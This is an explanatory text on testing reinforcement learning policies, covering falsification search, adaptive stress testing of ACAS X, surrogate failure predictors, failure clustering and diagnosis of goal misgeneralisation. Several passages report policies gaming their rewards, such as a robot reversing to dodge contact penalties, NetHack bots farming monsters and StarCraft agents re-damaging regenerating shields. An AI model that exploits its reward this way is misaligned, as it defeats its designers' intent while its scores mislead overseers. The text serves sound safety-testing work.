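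This simple method, called hill climbing, can get stuck because the robustness value depends only on the robot's closest approach to any object. If the robot passes a table leg at 0.3 metres, the value is 0.1. Moving the chair from 0.8 metres away to 0.5 then leaves the value at 0.1, so the program cannot tell that the move helped. Corso and colleagues describe smooth approximations of the robustness value, which can ease this problem by letting readings other than the worst one affect the value. Another remedy is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse scenario early in the search to move away from where it is stuck.

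Combining requirements measured in different units raises the scaling problem described earlier. Corso and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others (2019) that avoids this problem by keeping each requirement's value separate and using a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm to choose which value to reduce next. This kind of algorithm divides its attempts among several options according to their results so far.

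The requirement must also be one that a single run can violate. "The robot eventually reaches its dock" doesn't meet this condition, because a robot that hasn't arrived after an hour might still arrive later. Adding a 60-second deadline solves this.

A falsification program may find failures that hardly matter. If it controls the other traffic, it can make an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it. Some researchers penalise such scenarios in the score. In one example from the survey, the score penalises other vehicles for breaking traffic laws.

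### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure instead of the worst one. Their method needs a probability model of the disturbances, meaning everything uncertain in the surroundings, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. If p(x_t | s_t) is the probability of disturbance x_t in situation s_t, the aim is to

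maximise p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × … , subject to the run ending in a failure.

A second reinforcement learner chooses the disturbances. The system under test stays fixed while this learner practises against it, with the following reward:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at each step before the end
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the run was from failing

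The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. The distance term lets the learner distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened.

The tester now has a reward function to check, just as the policy's developers did. Suppose a person walks near the example robot for ten seconds, and each second either keeps going, with probability 0.9, or steps towards the robot, with probability 0.1. If the person never steps towards the robot, the logarithms of the probabilities add up to −1.05, and missing a collision by 0.5 metres lowers the total to −1.55. Suppose another run has two steps towards the robot and ends in a collision. Its logarithms add up to −5.45. With no bonus for failures, the harmless run scores higher, so the learner will settle on harmless runs. With a bonus of 100, the collision scores 94.55. A collision that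 takes three steps towards the robot scores 92.35, so the learner now favours the more likely failure.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

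The prototype was a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state, so the learner could not observe the situation directly. It chose the simulator's random seeds instead. A seed fixes the simulator's random numbers, so replaying a sequence of seeds reproduces the same flight. The learner stored these sequences as a branching tree and picked the next seed by

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree and n is the number of times the learner has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds that the learner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

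The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search found one in 25 of 100 starting situations. Lee and colleagues picked starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not collision rates. When a search fails, they cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it.

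Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the instruction to climb took that pilot's aircraft towards the other one. With three aircraft, the search found cases where all three received conflicting messages and the system told them all to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

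Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre sharply towards another aircraft, which Lee and colleagues consider even rarer than their model predicts. The method is only as good as its probability model, which can overestimate or underestimate how likely a disturbance is. For the example robot, a model built from adults walking past would assign a low probability to a toddler sitting down behind it.

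A variant runs two systems side by side and rewards the search for finding failures that occur in only one of them. Lee and colleagues used it to compare a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, the system it replaces. An engineer could use it to check whether a retrained policy fails where the old one did not.

### Genetic search and boundary states

Several older methods borrow from software testing. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of tests, combines and alters those with the best scores, and repeats this over many generations. Zolfagharian and colleagues used one in a tool called STARLA, where each test is a whole episode. To combine two episodes, STARLA finds a point in one that closely matches a point in the other, judged by the policy's estimated value for each available action, then swaps the endings. It also alters the situation at a random point in an episode and runs the policy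 from there. Some of the combined episodes may be impossible, so after the search STARLA runs the most promising ones and discards any that the policy would not follow.

They tried STARLA on two standard tasks. In Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task mentioned earlier, a failure meant the cart left the track. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a failure meant the car crossed the left edge. With the same number of test episodes, STARLA found more failures than random testing did, with 2,367 against 1,789 in Cart Pole and 466 against 390 in Mountain Car.

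These gains are modest, and the policies were easy to break. The Cart Pole budget was 5,441 episodes, so about a third of the random tests failed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how STARLA would perform on a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs.

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) search for dangerous situations without running the policy. Their program tries one action after another until it completes the task, backing up and trying a different action whenever it reaches an unsafe state. If the outcome of an action is partly random, the program repeats the action often enough that rare outcomes are likely to occur. For a 90 percent chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 0.1, it needs log(0.1)/log(0.9), or about 22, repetitions.

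The program ends up with one successful route and a list of the points on it where it had to back up. These are boundary states, from which the task is still possible but a wrong action can make failure certain. The tester places the policy in each boundary state and in the states just before and after it on the route, and counts how often it escapes. For the example robot at full speed, which needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, a boundary state would be about 13 centimetres from a wall. Tappler and colleagues demonstrated the method on policies trained to play *Super Mario Bros.*

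Testers can randomly vary a successful route to produce many different ones, a technique called fuzzing. These routes take the policy into unfamiliar situations, where testers compare its performance with that of the varied routes.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

All of these searches must run the system or the simulator many times. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) reduced the number of test runs by using data that developers already have. A policy fails often early in training, and the training program can record each episode's starting conditions and outcome. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

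To search for failures, the program draws a large random sample of starting conditions, and the network quickly predicts the probability of failure for each one. The program then runs the policy only from the conditions with the highest predicted probabilities. If the policy passes, the program draws a new sample.

They tested five policies on each of two simulated tasks. In one, a humanoid robot had to stay standing from a range of starting poses. In the other, a car had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range across the five policies in brackets.

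| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Standing humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure in the median humanoid policy, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and found one after six minutes of testing. The humanoid had been trained for about 300,000 episodes, and the same number of random tests would still have had a more than 5 percent chance of missing every failure. A tester who ran a few thousand would probably have concluded that the robot never falls.

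The method assumes that early and final versions of a policy fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the probability of failure separates into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. Suppose an awkward pose has a difficulty of 1 and an easy one 0.1. An early version with a weakness of 0.5 falls in 50 percent of runs from the awkward pose and 5 percent from the easy one. A final version with a weakness of 0.0001 falls in 0.01 percent of runs from the awkward pose and 0.001 percent from the easy one. The awkward pose is ten times as risky for both versions, so the network can learn the ranking from the early version, where failures are common. Misjudging how weak the final version is doesn't affect the search, because the search uses only the ranking.

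Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. A simpler method in the same experiments relies even more on earlier failures, because it only reruns the starting conditions that caused them during training. It needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a humanoid fall. But one of the five humanoid policies had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell when started from others.

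Reward hacking could break the assumption more thoroughly. Early versions of the example robot drive in all directions and bump into whatever is in front of them, until they learn to avoid the penalty for front contacts. The final version reverses around the room. A network trained on the early versions would rate rooms with furniture ahead of the robot high, and a room with clear floor ahead and a chair behind low. For the final version, the second room is the dangerous one, so the difficulty g(x) has changed. Including runs from late in training would help, as would reserving part of the test budget for random scenarios.

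### Imagined test runs

Software engineers call a predictor of this kind a surrogate model, because it stands in during the search for the simulator, which takes more compute. INDAGO, which Biagiola and Tonella published in 2024, builds on the work of Uesato and colleagues. It trains a small network on the starting conditions and outcomes in the training log, then uses a genetic algorithm or hill climbing to look for conditions with a high predicted probability of failure. Both searches start from failures in the log.

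Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, point out that a network of this kind uses only the beginning and end of each episode. Their system, DreamTest, also learns from what happened in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a situation develops step by step. Given a new starting condition, the model predicts the policy's next action and its result, and repeats this until it expects the episode to end. It imagines several episodes for each condition and averages their scores. The score of one imagined episode is

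s = Σ P(the episode ends at step t) × P(failure, if it ends at step t)

An imagined drive might have a 30 percent chance of ending at step 10, with a failure probability of 0.9, and a 70 percent chance of ending at step 30, with a failure probability of 0.1. Its score would be (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34. Only the highest-scoring scenarios go to the real simulator.

Xu and colleagues used three benchmarks: parking a car among other cars, keeping a humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, in which a simulated car steers from camera images. Each method could run 50 scenarios in the simulator. The table shows the average number of new failures for the best combination of DreamTest and a search algorithm, and for the best competing combination.

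| Benchmark | DreamTest | Best competitor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The humanoid gain may be due to chance, because the ten repetitions varied too much to rule this out. Random testing found fewer than one failure per 50 runs in Parking and DonkeyCar.

Imagining the episode matters most when a failure develops over time. Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with a version that used the same trained network but rated each scenario directly, without imagining a run. In DonkeyCar, removing the imagined run lowered the score for ranking failures above passes from 0.393 to 0.177. A random ranking would score about 0.115. For the humanoid, the score hardly changed, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

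During an imagined run, DreamTest predicts the policy's actions from the training log instead of running the policy itself, so it may poorly represent behaviour that appeared only late in training. Xu and colleagues suggest using the real policy in future work.

### Old failure labels

The training log records what each version of the policy did, and earlier evaluations of these predictors treated those records as correct for the final policy. Xu and colleagues reran many of the logged scenarios with the final policy, and the outcome changed in 2.0 percent of them for Parking, 7.9 percent for the humanoid and 10.0 percent for DonkeyCar.

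These percentages are small because most scenarios passed both times. The change was much larger among the scenarios recorded as failures. The Parking log had a failure rate of 2.6 percent, or about 118 of the 4,547 rerun scenarios. When rerun, 71 of those 118 passed, so most of the failures in the log were not faults of the final policy. By the same calculation, roughly 59 percent of the humanoid failures and 38 percent of the DonkeyCar failures also disappeared.

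In DonkeyCar, 291 scenarios that had passed during training failed with the final policy, more than the 227 that went from fail to pass. Some of these changes may be random variation, since Xu and colleagues ran each scenario only once. Others may have occurred because the policy lost skills as training went on. Old labels can still help to train a predictor, but only a new run with the final policy can confirm a failure.

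### Searches steered by low reward

The searches described so far mostly use a measure of failure to decide where to look next. Many others look for scenarios in which the policy earns a low reward. This is convenient because the simulator already calculates the reward, and it works when low-reward scenarios are close to those in which the policy fails. But it is a poor way to find reward hacking, which earns a high reward.

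Suppose a tester runs the reversing version of the example robot for 60 seconds in each of three rooms. The margin is the robustness value for the rule that the robot must stay more than 0.2 metres from the furniture on every side.

| Room | Behaviour | Return | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | Reverses at 0.5 m/s | 30 | 0.70 m |
| Chair beside the robot's path | Reverses at 0.5 m/s | 30 | 0.05 m |
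| Narrow corridor | Moves forward at 0.2 m/s | 12 | 0.10 m |

A search for low reward would pick the corridor and then try narrower ones, where the robot is slow and careful, whereas a search for a low margin would pick the room with the chair. Moving the chair 10 centimetres closer to the robot's path lowers the margin to −0.05 metres, which breaks the rule, while the return stays at 30.

The search for low-reward runs could still find the failure by accident if something other than the reward decides whether each run passes. If the reward decides, the search won't reveal the failure however many runs it tries.

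Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide some evidence on how using reward affects a search. They compared several methods on policies that failed in fewer than 0.3 percent of random tests. One method, MDPFuzz, alters earlier tests, favouring those that earned low rewards or led to unfamiliar situations. Their own method, Prior Random Testing, ignores reward. The table gives the number of tests needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 searches.

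| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Mountain Car | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

In Cart Pole, every passing run earns the same reward, so rewards can't be used to tell which passing runs came close to failing. MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing, not counting the 2,000 passing tests it received in advance. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad, some safe starting conditions earn low rewards and may misdirect the search. In Mountain Car, by contrast, low-reward runs surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed an average of 96 tests to find one. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues had to switch off the part of MDPFuzz that looks for unfamiliar situations, because preparing it would have taken more than 12 days.

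None of these four tasks involves reward hacking. The failing runs earned the lowest rewards in every task, so testers could at least recognise a failure by its low reward once the search had reached one. This would not work for a policy that exploits its reward, because it can earn a high reward while behaving in unintended ways. The experiments therefore probably understate the problem.

### Steering by an independent criterion

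Prior Random Testing replaces the reward with the engineer's judgement about which scenarios are hardest. For Cart Pole, these start with the cart far from the centre and the pole already tilting, at the limits of the allowed ranges. The method tests near these limits early and spreads the remaining tests evenly.

The method places each new test far from the existing ones, working through the parameters one at a time. Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the tests so far are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the largest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from the nearest tests, while the upper limit, 1, is 0.3 from the nearest test, so the next test goes at or close to 1. If the hardest scenarios lie in the middle of the range, the engineer can rearrange the scale so that the method starts there.

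The engineer's judgement can be wrong. Lin and colleagues expected Mountain Car to be hardest from a standstill at the bottom of the valley, at a position of about −0.5, but the failures were nearer −0.3. This is partly why their method needed 444 tests on Mountain Car. The method still beat random testing, since it eventually covers the whole range.

For the example robot, the engineer could let the starting velocity range from 0.5 metres per second in reverse to 0.5 forward. The method will then try fast reversing early, because it is at one limit of the range. If the engineer assumes forward motion and only includes speeds from 0 to 0.5, the method will never try reversing.

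STARLA guides its search by scoring each episode in three ways. The first score is the reward, with low values preferred. The second is the probability of a failure, estimated by a separate predictor trained on episodes labelled by whether they broke a safety requirement. The third is how narrowly the policy preferred its chosen action to the next best, on the theory that a small change can tip an uncertain policy into a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues illustrate the need for the second score with a highway car that earns reward for speed. When the car goes so fast that it is hard to control, its reward is high, so the first score steers the search away from the episode, but the failure predictor can still flag it.

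A predictor can be no more independent than the labels it is trained on. If the log for the example robot counts only contacts on the front bumper, it records a run that backs into six chairs as a success, and a predictor trained on it would learn to rate reversing as safe. DreamTest's training data include what the policy observed and did at every step. An engineer whose log also includes positions could work out contacts on every side and correct the labels before training the predictor.

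The return of each failure that a search finds is also worth recording. A low return suggests that the policy has not yet learned the task or has met something unfamiliar, while a high return suggests that the reward needs checking.

### Many failures or one failure repeated

If a search finds 500 failures, they may all come from a single fault. Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of policies trained with eight different algorithms on the three simpler tasks. Many failures were in solid blocks, where neighbouring tests also failed, while others were isolated points. Suppose the example robot hits a chair whenever the chair stands within a square of floor 20 centimetres wide. A search that moves the chair in one-centimetre steps can find about 400 failures there, and a single repair may remove them all.

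An automatic search can find many failures that share a starting situation, because it returns to places that scored well. In the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS, Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best flights from each. They found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from ten starting situations. The reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 starting situations.

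Searches that start from known failures can mostly reproduce those failures. DreamTest with a genetic algorithm produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests on DonkeyCar, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the training log. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure as new only if its starting conditions differ from those of every logged failure when rounded to four decimal places. Near copies can still count as new under this rule. If positions are in metres, for example, moving a chair by one millimetre is enough.

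To group near copies, Xu and colleagues compare what happened during the failed runs, following a method from INDAGO:

1. Record one informative measurement at every step, such as the height of the humanoid's torso or the car's distance from the centre of the road.
2. Pad the shorter recordings with zeros so that all have the same length.
3. Sort the recordings into k groups with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each recording to the nearest of k averages, recalculates the averages and repeats.
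4. Count how many groups contain at least one failure from a given search.

By this count, the 3.8 new failures that the genetic algorithm found on DonkeyCar covered only 1.1 groups on average. Ranking a fresh random sample of roads with the same predictor gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate predictor kept the genetic algorithm in one region of dangerous roads, where small changes reproduced the same crash. With less accurate predictors, the algorithm searched more widely and found more kinds of failure.

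The number of groups depends on k, which the tester chooses. With k = 2, no search can cover more than two groups, and with a very large k, almost every failure is in its own group. Xu and colleagues repeated the count for every k from 2 to 40. DreamTest covered the most groups at most settings, though some competing methods did better on DonkeyCar when k was small.

The choice of measurement matters more for unintended behaviour. If an engineer groups the example robot's failures by its distance from the nearest object, a forward collision and a reverse collision can produce identical recordings and fall into one group. Adding the direction of travel separates them. The padding can also split one kind of failure into two groups, because the same collision at 10 seconds and at 40 seconds gives two very different recordings. Lining up the recordings at the moment of failure would probably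 help.

A search can also concentrate so heavily on one region that it misses whole groups of failures. Lin and colleagues ran 20 searches in Mountain Car using a method that trains a generative model to propose tests, and only one found any failure within the limit of 100,000 tests per search. Another method found many failures in Cart Pole but none in one part of the range where other methods found some. Once an engineer has enough examples of one kind of failure, it is therefore worth excluding that region and restarting the search elsewhere.

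Xu and colleagues describe their groups as only a proxy for distinct faults. Two groups may come from the same fault, and one group may include several faults. An engineer can start by replaying one run from each group, including groups with a single member, since that run may be the search's only example of its fault.

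## Finding and explaining behaviour that no criterion describes

These searches all look for violations of a written criterion. If the example robot's designers had written a rule about contact but none about progress, a robot circling on open floor would pass every test, however long the search ran. Somebody has to notice the circling before anyone can write a rule against it, so testers also need to look at runs that passed.

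### Watching runs across the range of returns

The highest-scoring runs deserve at least as much attention as the failures and low-scoring runs that testers naturally replay, because a policy that exploits its reward earns a high return. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters, because that also raised the score. Testers could not have detected this from the score alone, as with the StarCraft policies that left their area of control.

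A tester can learn a lot from a few well-chosen recordings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain something odd. A tester who watches 30 runs at random has about a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one odd run. If all 20 are among the 100 runs with the highest returns, and the tester watches ten of those, ten of the 100 with the lowest returns and ten from in between, the chance rises to about 90 percent. If the odd runs are spread evenly over the range instead, this method does about as well as random choice.

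### Logging what the reward leaves out

Nobody can watch every run, but a program can record measurements of the task during all of them. The most useful measurements are not part of the reward, because they can move in a different direction from it. The table shows an invented log for the example robot, averaged over 60-second runs at four checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at different stages of training).

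| Training episodes | Return | Contacts on any side | Share of distance in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 48% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 22 | 3 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 30 | 6 | 100% |

The return rises and the contacts fall over the first 5,000 episodes, as the designers would hope. After that both rise, so a tester should watch runs from the 5,000- and 10,000-episode checkpoints to see what changed.

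A policy trained to play Pokémon Red shows the same pattern. Whidden (2024), quoted by Dharna and colleagues, rewarded it for producing screen images unlike any it had seen. This worked well at first, and the policy soon left the starting room. Outdoors, it stayed near some animated water and flowers, where the picture kept changing. It kept collecting novelty reward there without making progress across the map, which a plot of the area explored alongside the reward would have shown.

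In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) kept a log of this kind for a simulated game of hide-and-seek. They recorded how far the players moved boxes and ramps, and how many they locked in place. The reward was a poor guide to progress because each team's reward depended on how well the other team played. The object measurements showed most changes of strategy clearly, but box movement rose only slightly when one team learned to ride around on top of boxes. They also point out that a measure of absolute movement does not show its direction.

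The log should still include the return. Of the eight driving publications with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three reported the return of the trained policies. The others reported measures such as collisions. Without the return, a reader cannot tell whether a car crashed often because the reward allowed it or because training had not raised the reward much. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the return with and without any shaping terms the designer has added.

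### Inspecting small groups

Engineers can sort passing runs by behaviour, as they sort failures. Suppose a tester groups 1,000 passing runs of a repaired robot by how much of its distance it drove in reverse and how much of the floor it covered. The groups might contain 910, 75, 12 and 3 runs. Watching two or three runs from the group of 910 gives a fair idea of ordinary behaviour. The groups of 12 and 3 are small enough to watch in full, and they contain the runs that an average would hide.

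Small groups are often harmless, such as runs in which the robot started in a corner. Combinations of measurements that should be impossible are also worth checking. If the log shows that the robot visited 40 squares of floor while its wheels hardly turned, either a measurement is wrong or the robot has found a way of moving that nobody planned for.

### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Batra and colleagues (2024) taught a simulated humanoid to move forward, aiming for as many different gaits as possible. They sorted the gaits by the share of time that each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). They came across a group with a share of 0, which they had assumed no walking robot could achieve.

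In tasks like this, the simulator usually ends the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time on robots that have already fallen. It also helps the learning algorithm, which scores each action by the rewards that follow it. If a robot walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor, the penalties for thrashing lower the scores of the good steps.

Batra and colleagues removed the height limit to see what would happen. They told Dharna and colleagues that the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground. The task rewarded forward motion but did not require the robot to use its feet. Until then, the height limit had implicitly required the robot to stay upright.

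A tester can look for other limits that do this by listing everything that ends or restricts an episode, such as a time limit, a boundary or a maximum speed, and lifting each one in simulation. The tester can then let the finished policy run past the limit to see what it would do on a real floor, where nothing resets the robot after a fall. Alternatively, the tester can train a new policy without the limit, as Batra and colleagues did, to see what the reward favours once the limit is gone. The hip-sliding robot is evidence about the task and does not show that a policy trained with the limit would ever slide.

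For the example robot, the obvious limit to lift is the 60-second episode length. In a ten-minute run, the robot might settle into a loop around the same table, which a one-minute run is too short to reveal.

### Separating the four causes

Once testers find an unwanted behaviour, they need to know which of the four causes listed earlier produced it. The table shows how each cause should affect the results of four tests.

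| Test | Wrong reward | Faulty simulator | Incomplete learning | Rule that fails in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the behaviour from the run and score it again | Score falls | Score falls | Score rises | Score rises |
| Find the best policy for the written reward | It behaves the same way | It behaves the same way in that simulator | It behaves differently | It behaves differently |
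| Replay in another simulator | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour usually remains | Behaviour usually remains |
| Go back to training conditions | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Behaviour disappears |

In real cases, two causes may act together. For example, a policy might exploit a simulator error that matters only because the reward leaves something out.

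### The minimal-alteration test

Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the observed run's score with that of the same run changed only enough to remove the unwanted behaviour. If the observed run scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole.

The example robot earns a return of 30 on its reversing drive. The smallest change that removes the reversing is to turn the robot round and let it follow the same path at the same speed. It then hits the same six pieces of furniture with its front bumper, and its return is 30 − 6 × 5 = 0, which is 30 points less than it earns by reversing.

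The result depends on what the tester alters. A tester who objects to the collisions could keep the robot in reverse and steer it around the furniture. The robot still covers 30 metres in 60 seconds, so its return is 30 with or without the six collisions, which suggests that the reward does not count them. Turning the robot round on open floor also leaves the return at 30, so reversing earns a higher return only where there is something to bump into.

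In the StarCraft project, the test would have worked without any training. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields, which grow back. The trained policies repeatedly let the enemy's shields recover and then damaged them again. If a tester edits such a run so that the units kill the enemy at the first opportunity, the repeated damage disappears and the return falls.

The tester cannot work out the effects of some alterations on paper. For example, moving the robot's path by 30 centimetres may bring it close to a different chair, which changes everything it does afterwards. The tester can instead script the altered drive, run it in the simulator and read off the return.

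Even when the unwanted run scores higher, the simulator may still be at fault. A robot that gains speed by exploiting an error in the simulated physics also scores higher than one that moves properly, so the tester still has to replay the run outside that simulator.

### Comparing with the best policy for the written reward

A policy can also do something unwanted that its reward does not favour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a study of a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, gives an unusually clear example. A simulated agent moves around a five-by-five grid. It starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode with a penalty of 10, and each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1.

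Students using the tool can edit these rewards. If they change the pit's reward from −10 to +5, the agent learns to jump into a pit. This happened in all ten of Jueng's training runs, and it looks like a typical case of reward hacking.

It isn't, because the goal is still worth more than the pit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two routes are worth

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

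pit: 5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

An agent that maximised its reward would walk past the pits to the goal. The trained agent never learned to do this because a pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agent rarely reached the goal during training. The cause is incomplete learning, which Jueng reports first mistaking for reward hacking.

By the same calculation, the pit becomes the better choice when its reward exceeds 7.774. At +20, the route to the pit is worth 16.86. The agent again jumped in on all ten runs, this time because the reward made the pit the better choice. The behaviour looks the same at +5 and +20, but more exploration would help only at +5. At +20, it would make the agent more certain to jump.

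Jueng found the best policy with value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the rewards to calculate what each square is worth. This is easy with 25 squares but infeasible for a robot with a camera. An upper bound on the total reward is often enough. The example robot cannot move faster than 0.5 metres per second, so no policy can earn more than 30 in 60 seconds. The reversing drive earns exactly 30, so incomplete learning cannot explain it.

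Where no such bound exists, an engineer can script a well-behaved drive and compare its return with the learned policy's, or train again from a policy that already behaves well. If the new policy still behaves well after training and has a higher return than the old one, the old one had stopped learning too early. If training pushes it back to the unwanted behaviour, the reward or the simulator favours that behaviour.

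### Replaying in another simulator

A tester checks the simulator by running the policy from the same starting conditions in a second simulator with a different physics engine. Replaying the recorded motor commands is less reliable, because small differences between the simulators build up and the robot may miss the chair for reasons unrelated to the fault.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy to play the game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. Dharna and colleagues recount that the policy learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the imitation from launching fireballs, and even put out fireballs that had begun to form. Moving in these ways has no such effect in the real game, so the real game served as the second simulator. A behaviour that appears in both simulators may still depend on an error they share, which is a problem of moving from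 simulation to hardware.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The remaining cause is a rule that fails in new conditions. In goal misgeneralisation, the policy keeps its skills in those conditions but uses them to reach the wrong outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

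Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The policy still dodged the enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same result, and the policy had learned to go right. The reward was correct, and measuring the return on the training levels could not have revealed which rule the policy had learned.

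The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. If the player died or got stuck, the policy lacked the skill for the level, but if the player reached the end without the coin, the policy had the skill and was pursuing the wrong goal. Someone testing a robot can likewise distinguish one that struggles to move around a new room from one that drives smoothly to the wrong place.

This test needs a baseline because a player running to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, the trained policy got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline policy got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could simply reflect the trained policy's greater skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues built their baseline by making the coin invisible and counting how often the player would have touched it.

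A tester using this method has to guess which features always accompanied success in training, and other guesses can explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun policy might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right".

It is hard to predict which feature a policy will pick up. In another of their tests, a policy trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained more than 100 policies to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then placed each policy in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, across 100 episodes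 for each of 276 pairs.

The choices were orderly. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score, much as chess players get ratings from their games. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object about 90 percent of the time for pairs they had held back. So, at least in a maze, behaviour outside the training conditions can be systematic enough to map with a series of forced choices.

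### A robot arm that followed the camera

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found a similar problem on a physical robot arm, though their policy learned from demonstrations rather than from a reward. One set of demonstrations showed one task from camera position A, and another set showed a different task from position B. When the researchers gave the robot the instruction for the second task with the camera in position A, it carried out the first task, because it had learned to go by the camera position and ignore the instruction.

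Swapping a pairing is also an easy test to run on the example robot. If all the furniture in the training rooms was dark and all the floors were light, a policy could avoid collisions by steering away from dark patches. To check for this, the tester sets up a room with a white chair and a dark rug. If the robot drives around the rug and into the chair, it has learned a rule about colour.

### Adding the missing variety

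The usual way to fix a misleading feature is to break its correlation with the intended goal during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough to train policies that found coins anywhere.

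These figures do not apply to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of the training mazes. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1 percent of the mazes was enough to stop the mouse from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

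A small share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner may fail to correct the policy because they barely affect its average return. Suppose the best possible return in any maze is 1, and these mazes make up 1 percent of the total. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, which a tester would not see on a graph.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that choose training mazes by regret, which is the best possible return in a maze minus the return that the policy earned. If the policy ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes with cheese away from the corner, so training uses them more often. With these methods, the mouse learned to find the cheese even when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1 percent of the original mazes.

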